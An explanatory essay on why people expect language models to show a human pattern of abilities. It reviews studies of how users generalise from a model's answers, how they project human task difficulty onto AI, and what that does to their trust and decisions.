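# Expecting a human pattern of abilities from language models

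## What it means to expect a human pattern of abilities

In early 2026, a question circulated among chatbot users about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models once each, and 42 answered "walk", even though the car has to be there to be washed. The previous summer, The Indian Express reported, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

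Language models are programs that take in text and produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Anyone who uses one has to guess what else it can do from the little they have seen of it, and they usually base the guess on their experience with people. For example, we expect a person who can solve olympiad mathematics problems to know, without being reminded, to bring the car to a car wash. A model's competence profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly across many tasks. The human-profile assumption is that this pattern matches a person's, so that abilities that go together in people also go together in the model, and tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for both.

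### The argument

Written out, the reasoning is short:

- The system did A.
- People who can do A can do B.
- So the system can do B.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote in a 2017 essay that when people hear a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed it. He later restated this as a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". In a passage of the 2017 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks describes the habit as something everyone has inherited or learned, and it works when people judge each other.

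The inference works because its premise about people is true, or true enough, but its conclusion is about a model. The observer knows roughly how likely a person who can do task A is to be able to do task B, P(B | A, person), but needs the same probability for a model, P(B | A, model). The two probabilities may be close for some pairs of tasks and far apart for others, and experience with people can't show which pairs are which.

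It helps to ask why B goes with A in people at all. Olympiad training teaches nobody that a car wash can only wash a car that is there. The medallist picked that up as a small child, long before the mathematics. Since everyone who reaches the mathematics has come through a childhood, the mathematics is a reliable sign of what childhood teaches. For a system that reached the mathematics by another route, the sign may be worthless. (It may also still be good, if the other route happens to pass through the same places. That takes evidence about the system.)

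An observer who expects a human pattern of abilities can overestimate what a non-human can do, as happened with a horse called Clever Hans in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A person who gives the right answers to sums can add, so many scientists concluded that Hans could add. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that the horse failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was reading small signals in human faces. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

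The same premise can also lead an observer to underestimate a model. If people who can do A can do B, then a person who can't do B can't do A. An observer who applies this to a model that tells its user to walk to the car wash will conclude that the model can't really do mathematics, and that any olympiad problems it solved must have been some kind of trick. This inference is as justified as the optimistic one, since both rest on the same fact about people, so anyone who rejects the optimistic inference should reject this one too.

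*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as two opposite errors. For the error of underestimating, it borrows the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial", which means missing or dismissing a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against overestimating them. They suspect these researchers have a decent motive, which is to temper exaggerated claims, but they don't think a bias in one direction corrects a bias in the other.

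### Words with predictions inside them

People rarely spell the argument out, and usually imply it by their choice of word. A teacher who reports that a pupil understands fractions may have watched her do a dozen sums. The next teacher will assume that she can also do a thirteenth, notice when half of something comes out larger than the whole, and share out a cake. The word "understands" summarises many abilities that the speaker never checked. This is a useful shorthand for pupils because these abilities tend to occur together in them.

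The phrase "passed the bar exam" works the same way. When it describes a person, a law firm learns the exam result and also expects someone who can follow a client's muddled story and notice when two instructions conflict. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had scored highly on the Uniform Bar Exam, which would-be lawyers sit in much of the United States. This gave readers definite information about GPT-4's exam performance, but the phrase also led them to expect the abilities it implies in a person. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) argues that two of the assumptions people make about human candidates are not safe for a machine: that they have not already seen the questions, and that someone who answers one question correctly can answer a very similar one.

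Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, blames this mistake on what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. People use "think" and "intelligence" for both a machine's particular feat and the broad ability a human would need for it. One of his examples is a program that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gave that label could also point to the baby and would know where to hold its bottle, but the program could do neither. His other example is chess, where computers had long beaten every human player but could not explain to a learner why one kind of move is better than another. Later systems can do some of what these could not, but his point about the words still holds.

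Fluent language probably prompts more of these inferences than anything else, since it is the first thing a chatbot user sees. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people project human likeness onto things that talk to them in fluent English. An adult who writes clear paragraphs on tax law generally knows some tax law and can also handle everyday tasks, such as getting a dirty car washed.

People who deny that language models reason still make predictions based on that denial. Brooks also holds that language models "cannot reason at all", and that calling what they do reasoning leads to gross failures in predicting how well they will work. It seems fair to judge a word by the predictions it leads to, but the denial does badly on that test too. Someone who took it at face value is unlikely to have predicted that a model would solve five out of six olympiad problems. When the aim is prediction,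 it is often better to set the word aside and ask which further tasks each side expects the system to manage.

### How developers make a language model

Whether the premise about people also holds for language models depends partly on how a model acquires its abilities. Developers build a model in stages, none of which is much like the way a child learns.

They begin with a neural network, a program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters (about 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020). Mitchell describes the procedure in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the words "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. A separate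 program then adjusts the parameters so that the word that really came next would get a higher probability, and the cycle repeats over web pages, books and transcripts on an enormous scale. This is next-word prediction, or autoregression. (In practice the unit is often a piece of a word.)

Training reduces a language model's total penalty over all the text it is trained on. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually followed, its penalty for that word is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or for how hard a person would find the task it belongs to, so truth and difficulty affect training only by affecting which words follow which.

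At this stage, the network continues text rather than answering questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on conversations and instructions, and they pay people to compare several of its replies to the same request and pick the best. The developers then use those choices as data for more training. This makes the model more helpful and polite, and also moves it towards whatever the people comparing replies happen to like.

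Since about 2024, many developers have added a large amount of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and computer code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Before each answer, the model writes intermediate text called a chain of thought. Models with this extra training are called reasoning models, and Millière and Rathkopf give OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as early examples. The method depends on having answers to check against, which are plentiful in mathematics but scarce for errands.

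### Competence and performance

Developers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of more than eight thousand school-level arithmetic word problems, and the score is the share that a model gets right. The score records what the model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, call this performance and distinguish it from competence, which is what the model is able to do.

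Millière and Rathkopf define the terms so that they fit machines without any talk of knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour comes to some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics in the exam has competence and performs badly. (Brooks uses "competence" more widely, for the whole range of things a person could do who can do this one. In the narrower sense, a model may have full competence at A and none at B.)

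There is some quite good evidence that language models, like a student who panics in an exam, can fail a test of an ability they have. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. So the test conditions explain at least a large part of the original gap. A reasoning model may also fail a problem with a short chain of thought and solve it with a longer one, just as a student may fail a sum in her head and solve it with pen and paper.

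The wording of the question can also hide an ability. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can directly compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the direct comparison often makes the model look more capable. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) accordingly treats the model's probabilities as evidence of its competence and its prompted answers as performance. This distinction is straightforward for grammar, but it is less clear what the corresponding measurement would be for drafting a contract.

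*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to the car-wash question and others like it. It calls the failures "elicitation, not competence" because models could often supply the missing common sense once the experimenters removed the distracting task. But the experimenters tested this only in cases where the model had already identified the problem and complied with the request anyway, so the finding is weaker evidence about cases where the model never identified it.

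"Ideal conditions" can be stretched to include so many hints that almost any failure counts as a failure of performance rather than ability, and a defender of the model can always propose one more hint. A user who gave no hints still gets the failed answer. For prediction, the useful claim is usually a narrow one, that a model can do B when given specific instructions and a specific amount of room to work.

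### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged"

Researchers knew long before language models that tasks easy for humans can be hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has worked on them for an immense time, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because humans are still bad at it. Many early AI researchers had judged difficulty for machines by difficulty for humans. Their programs could do logic and algebra, which educated people find difficult, so they expected vision and common sense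 to follow soon, but those took decades longer.

The paradox roughly reverses the human order of difficulty, which would still be useful for forecasting. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which will prove easy or hard. It also fits the car wash question poorly, because that question requires no eyes or hands and reaches the model as text, the form the model handles best.

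The word now used for the mismatch, "jagged", comes from a field experiment with consultants. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks well within AI's reach and others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", beyond it. On a map where tasks that people find equally hard lie at equal distances from the centre, the boundary of what a system with a human profile can do would be roughly a circle. The frontier they described would be farther from the centre in some directions than in others.

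Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later to point to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before. O'Toole (2026) traced the exchange in *Phrase*, for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy gave examples from that summer's models. They solved complex mathematical problems, but one of them wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. They could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers from pictures but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

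Karpathy twice qualified "jagged" with "by human standards", which is necessary because every person's abilities are uneven too. A jagged profile is one whose peaks and gaps differ markedly from the human pattern, so the description depends on a claim about humans. Karpathy claimed that in people, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". He offered this as common knowledge, without data, and "linearly" is surely too tidy. Still, he stated the premise about as plainly as anyone has, and he did so to deny that it holds for models.

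Karpathy did not consider the gaps fundamental and expected better training to close them, above all training that gave models some knowledge of what they do and don't know. By late 2025, he was attributing the peaks to what models are optimised for (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025). Human brains, he wrote, were optimised for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while language models were optimised for imitating text, collecting rewards in maths puzzles and winning upvotes from users. As a result, a model's abilities "spike" near subjects where a program can check the answers. Karpathy inferred this from how developers build models and had not measured the effect. If he is right, anyone guessing a model's strengths should first ask what its developers could mark automatically, and then how hard people find the task.

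## How people predict a model from the answers they have seen

People who have seen a chatbot answer one question usually have a view on whether it could answer the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. The function takes a first question, the model's answer (marked right or wrong) and a second question, and returns the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer the second question correctly.

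To measure how seeing one answer changes people's predictions, researchers surveyed paid online participants. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The difference between the two estimates measured the effect of seeing that answer. The survey did not name a specific model, and each participant worked through 15 pairs of questions.

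The questions came from two benchmarks. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to high-school chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard collects puzzles that its makers expected to be difficult for language models, and the survey used 22 of its tasks. Together, the benchmarks supplied 16,347 questions across 79 tasks.

In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind about the model. This is reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is no reason to think better of a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those over seven rounds. They ended with 18,972 examples. Because the pairs were selected this way, the examples show how people generalise when they do,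 but are of little use for estimating how often that happens.

### How predictable the revisions are

For a final test, they collected at least eight responses to each of 492 new pairs and took the majority view on whether the belief should change. They scored each prediction method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a pair that changed beliefs above a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which had the text of both questions, reached 0.81. GPT-4, given ten examples, reached only 0.64. These results suggest that people revise their beliefs in a predictable way, and that much of the pattern depends on what the questions are about.

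People revised their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average chance of a revision, as estimated with the BERT predictor, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The relative difficulty of the two questions also seemed to matter. A correct answer to a basic question about colour barely changed beliefs about whether the model could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Vafa and colleagues warn that this interpretation of the examples does not hold universally, but it is what one would expect if participants were judging the model by how hard the questions are for humans.

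A smaller experiment compared how well people make the same inference about other people and about models. Participants knew that the answers came from either AI systems or humans, but not which. The questions were limited to high-school chemistry and three-object logic puzzles. Participants' confidence matched the accuracy of other people better than that of language models. Their predictions were correct more often for humans than for models, both when they expected a right answer and when they expected a wrong one. The evidence is slim, because the experiment used only two tasks and 15 people supplied the human answers, but few of the other experiments test the inference on both people and models.

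### When the better model serves its user worse

If one model gets right everything that another gets right, and more besides, it can't score lower on a benchmark, where both face the same questions. Users, however, choose what to ask, and they choose differently for different models. Vafa and colleagues write the performance a user actually gets as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h* is the share of use that the person gives to question *x* after getting to know model *f*, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A better model has a higher *t*, but it may also tempt the user into a worse *h*. They prove that for almost any pair of models, some pattern of use puts the weaker one ahead. The proof is easy, because it lets the user pick the worst possible questions for the stronger model. Whether real users do anything like this is an empirical matter.

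How confident a user must be before using a model depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the user gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one. A user who believes the model has probability *b* of being right expects to gain *b* − α(1 − *b*), which is positive when *b* is above α/(1 + α). If the user loses as much from a mistake as they gain from a right answer, the threshold for using the model is 50%. If they lose nine times as much, the threshold is 90%.

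In an example with invented numbers, an office manager has 100 letters to translate, 100 contracts to search for dates, and 100 notice periods to calculate. She has briefly tried two models and formed a belief about how well they would do each job.

| Job | Small model: her belief | Small model: true accuracy | Large model: her belief | Large model: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 92% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
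| Find the dates | 60% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Calculate the notice period | 40% | 30% | 92% | 70% |

A user saw a small model get a date wrong and lowered her opinion of it. She saw a large model pick the right dates out of a complicated contract and concluded that it could also count the days between them, since any person who could read that contract could do so.

When a mistake cancels one right answer (α = 1), she gives the small model the first two jobs and gets 155 right answers and 45 wrong, for a net gain of 110. She gives the large model every job and gets 264 right and 36 wrong, for a net gain of 228. When a mistake cancels nine right answers, she gives the small model only the letters and gains 95 − 45 = 50. She still expects the large model to be right more than 90% of the time on every job, so she gives it everything again and ends at 264 − 324 = −60. The large model is better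 at every job, and she would have gained 140 with it if she had kept the notice periods for herself.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight models, using 500 sampled pairs of questions and a BERT-based estimate of people's beliefs. A model scores higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. The parameter α sets the weight on the doubt. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. At 99%, it had the lowest, 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the highest, 0.392.

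The order did reverse, but the margins are small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubted, on average, that the model would get those questions right. This implies that people gave Alpaca an average chance of about 61% of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and gave GPT-4 a point or two more. The result makes the reversal plausible for the models of 2023, but does not show that it harms users much.

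### Human difficulty projected onto a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise this way because they judge an AI system with the mental model that examiners use for pupils. In this mental model, each test-taker has a single level of ability, each task has a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard problem and failing an easy one reveal the most about ability, because weak pupils rarely do the former and strong pupils rarely do the latter.

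Dreyfuss and Raux then add the step that goes wrong. People know how hard a task is for humans, δ_H, but not how hard it is for the AI, δ_A, and the difficulty they perceive is a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ·δ_H + (1 − λ)·δ_A

At λ = 1 the person assumes that whatever is hard for humans is hard for the machine, and at λ = 0 the person ignores human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call this tendency Human Projection. It is the human-profile assumption limited to one subject and written as an equation.

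The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. The average online participant answered 67% correctly. ChatGPT's accuracy had almost no relation to how difficult a problem was for humans, measured by the share of participants who got it wrong. It failed around a fifth of the problems at every level, including the easiest.

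Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on these problems, with small payments for accuracy, and 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. The first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance on average, which was very nearly right. But they predicted around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, while its actual success rate did not vary with difficulty. Their overestimates on the easy problems roughly cancelled their underestimates on the hard ones.

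As problems got harder, the success people expected fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope as ChatGPT's among the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a human. Participants may therefore have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than only partly projecting the human pattern of difficulty onto it.

Next, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and could revise their prediction for another. As the theory predicts, a success on a hard problem raised predictions more than a success on an easy one. The difference was about 13 percentage points for the two groups of problems used, according to the regression estimates. Failures on easy problems lowered predictions more than failures on hard ones, but only by about 5 points.

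The experiment is better evidence of how people predict a model than of how models perform. Dreyfuss and Raux note that ChatGPT 3.5 was an old model, and they do not claim that accuracy stays flat as problems get harder for models in general. If a later model does worse on harder problems, the same beliefs would be more accurate even if people had learned nothing new.

### Errors that no person would make

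Projection can also put people off a system that works. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey responds to a parent's question by showing the closest match from a set of answers that humans have checked in advance. When it fails, it typically gives a sound answer to a different question.

Some of these failures resemble human mistakes more than others. A parent who asks which car seat brand to buy might get advice about where in the car to install the seat, or about the best baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a distracted person could give the first. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which parents rated both answers equally useless but considered one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other.

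In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw a chatbot give three good answers followed by two failures, and only the kind of failure varied between parents. Expected accuracy fell 80% more, and trust 75% more, among parents who saw the less reasonable failures. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of these parents chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable failures.

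Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is stronger evidence. Parents treated a strange mistake as a sign of a bad adviser. It probably would be in a person, but Dewey made strange mistakes because it measures similarity between texts differently from a human, and most of its answers were useful.

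### Confidence drawn from the explanation

In all these experiments people carried a judgement from one task to another, but they can also misjudge a single answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. The participants estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and the questions were either trivia or taken from MMLU.

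Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Users don't normally see those numbers. The comparison covered calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones, and is again measured by the AUC.

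The models' own confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. They also generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model on it.

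When the experimenters varied the explanations, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) similarly reports that people who checked claims with the help of retrieved passages or model explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in their wrong judgements.

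The choice of questions explains some of the overconfidence in the Steyvers experiments. The researchers deliberately chose questions spread across all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right most of the time would have overestimated the models' accuracy here, even without misreading their explanations. The choice of questions explains less well why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence separated the same answers much better.

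Matching a model's wording to its confidence partly remedies this. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that says "I am not sure" when the model's confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because people who recognised a doubtful answer mostly did not know a better one.

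This overconfidence may partly come from expecting a human pattern, since among people a full explanation is often a sign of knowledge. But participants could have been overconfident just because they found an explanation convincing, without assuming anything about which abilities go together.

### The consultants experiment

The best-known evidence that people misplace their trust in a model comes from a randomised experiment on professionals at work, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran with the Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reported the experiment and introduced the term "jagged" frontier. The peer-reviewed journal Organization Science published the paper in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

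The figures below come from a summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The participants were 758 consultants, about 7% of their firm's staff at that level. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

In one arm of the experiment, the consultants did work that GPT-4 could do well. They had 18 tasks, which involved developing an idea for a new product and planning how to bring it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work of about 40% higher quality, a gain of nearly one standard deviation.

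The other arm used a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with remarks in interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

This experiment is strong evidence that access to a capable model can make skilled people less accurate, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. It used one model, from 2023, and only one task beyond the model's abilities, which the researchers chose for that reason. A consultant's ordinary week may contain many such tasks or almost none. Later models may also solve that task, in which case researchers would need a new one to show the same effect.

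The fall in accuracy also doesn't show what the consultants were thinking. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute it to people misjudging whether a task is beyond the AI, and the human-profile assumption could produce that misjudgement. Someone who sees a model write good market plans might expect it to read a spreadsheet well too, as a human colleague could. But the two kinds of task were in separate arms of the experiment, so no consultant needed to generalise from success on one to success on the other. GPT-4 may have produced persuasive arguments for the wrong answer, much as in the experiments on explanations, or the consultants may not have checked its answers, to save effort. Any of these would lower the score. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the consultants beforehand what they expected of the model, and vary what they had already seen it do.

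### When the average is good and the gaps are hidden

A user could also make mistakes without having any theory of the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out what happens to someone who knows how good a model is on average but not which tasks it is good at.

He compares the model to a bridge across a river. The pylons are what the model knows, and the planks between them, which sag more over longer spans, are its guesses. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should refuse the bridge, but would accept it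 if given the engineer's figure.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer wanders randomly from each task to the next. The AI knows the answers at scattered points, which fall at random with an average density λ (unrelated to the λ of Dreyfuss and Raux). For a task between two known points, the AI's best guess is the straight line joining them. The expected squared error of that guess is

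σ² = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

so it is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a gap of length *X*, it comes to *X*/6.

Gaps average 1/λ in length, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap it falls in averages 2/λ. Someone who averages over gaps therefore expects an error of 1/(6λ), while the user faces an error of 1/(3λ), twice as much. Gans gives each user a tolerance for error, *q*, which is low when the stakes are high or checking takes a lot of work. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A user whose tolerance is between 1/(6λ) and 1/(3λ) would adopt it based on the average over gaps and end up worse off.

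Gans interprets larger models as having denser knowledge points, represented in the analogy by pylons. Doubling the density of pylons shortens spans of 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4 metres, which helps every walker. But walkers still spend 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the unevenness relative to the average is unchanged. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while headline scores rise.

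The doubling of error appears when a benchmark counts every gap once, whatever its length. If the benchmark drew its items from the tasks that users bring, it would report the 6.8 metres that walkers experience, and the paradox would disappear. Real benchmarks don't sample users' tasks this way, but it is also unclear whether they count gaps equally, so the factor of two is a property of the pylon model and not a measured fact about chatbots. The other half of the argument is more robust, because a user can't learn from even an accurate average whether today's task is beside a pylon or in the middle of a long span.

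That information would help users decide when to rely on a model. A walker who can see the pylons can use the 2-metre spans and avoid the 8-metre ones, and so benefits from a bridge that a blind walker should refuse. Gans calls a user with this information calibrated. The model's own confidence could provide it, but at present only imprecisely. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as published results suggest, with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the system has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. For every 100 questions, the user would receive 36 correct answers instead of 75.

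Gans's blind user makes a different mistake from the people in the earlier experiments. The blind user doesn't know which tasks the model does well, and so must accept all of its answers or none. The people whom Dreyfuss and Raux studied assumed that the model would find the same tasks hard that humans do, so they expected too much of it on some tasks and too little on others. They would have predicted its performance on the mathematics problems better if they had ignored human difficulty, because ChatGPT's accuracy did not vary with it.

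### Whether experience corrects the expectation

There is little direct evidence on whether these errors fade as people use the models. Vafa and colleagues recorded reactions to one answer at a time, and they say the human generalization function may change as people understand the models better.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave people a longer run of feedback. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, each coloured blue or green. The blue problems were grade-school level and the green ones were high-school level. Humans succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. For each problem, participants chose a human or the AI, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned a little money if it had. At the end, they chose a human or the AI to handle a final batch of each colour, for a larger reward. The best policy was to use humans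 for blue and the AI for green.

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI, and sees it beat humans on hard problems, concludes that it has more ability and expects it to beat them on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person settles on using the AI for everything or for nothing, never for only one kind of task. Using it for nothing can last indefinitely, because someone who never tries the AI gets no evidence against their low opinion of it.

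In one version of the experiment, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. In the other, it was a "black box", described without reference to a person. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of those who had worked with Morgan still gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black box group.

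So experience helped less when the AI looked like a person. The problems and success rates were the same in both versions, so this is among the more direct signs that comparing the AI to a human causes the error. However, the groups had only 59 and 58 people. In a larger first sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a black box also made participants less likely to use it for everything, but it did not make the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the problems by school level.

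The results also count against the strongest form of the theory. A majority chose the mixed policy even with Morgan, though people who project completely should not. It seems that most people can learn that a machine is better at the hard problems and worse at the easy ones when the evidence is clear enough.

The pattern was unusually easy to see in this experiment because there were only two kinds of task, the experimenters had coloured them, and accurate feedback came immediately. Gans treats ordinary learning as the much larger job of estimating reliability across many tasks from scattered trials. He derives a limit on how fast anyone can do this, which is severe when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Feedback is also often missing. A property manager who relies on a model for notice periods may not learn that one was wrong until a tenant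 disputes it.

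## Why an exam score tells less about a model than about a person

Many people hear about a model's exam results before they try it, because developers announce the results at launch and newspapers repeat them. An exam seems a safer basis for prediction than a few chats, since it has many questions and examiners have had years to improve it. A person's exam result predicts a good deal beyond the exam, but only under conditions that examiners can mostly take for granted when testing people.

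### How one test score predicts another in people

People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look quite different. The psychologist Charles Spearman analysed these correlations in 1904, mostly using school-like tasks. Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, reports that later, more detailed models share a strong general factor, which accounts for 30–70% of the variation between people. A century of data therefore supports Karpathy's remark that human abilities are "highly correlated", although a large share of the variation is specific to particular abilities.

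The simplest version, the one-factor model, treats each test score as a sum:

score = loading × general ability + specific part

Scores and general ability are both measured in standard deviations above or below the group's average. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and on a typical test about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. General ability is a single number for each person, and a test's loading is how strongly its score depends on general ability. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, such as a particular skill at that kind of question or luck on the day. The model's assumption is that this part is unrelated to general ability and to the specific parts of other tests.

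Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on general ability, an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7, and the two scores have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then the product of the loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A woman scores 2 standard deviations above average in vocabulary, higher than about 98% of people. Part of that score is probably luck or a flair for words, so the best estimate of her general ability is lower, at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Her expected arithmetic score is 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 standard deviations above average, higher than about 87% of people. This prediction is useful but loose, because if scores follow a bell curve, about one in eleven people with her vocabulary score will be below average in arithmetic.

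### Applying human loadings to a machine

A loading describes how scores vary within the group that took the tests, and it can change when the group changes. For example, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children aged four to twelve, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. It barely predicts vocabulary among adults, so finding the correlation in children would be no reason to expect it in adults.

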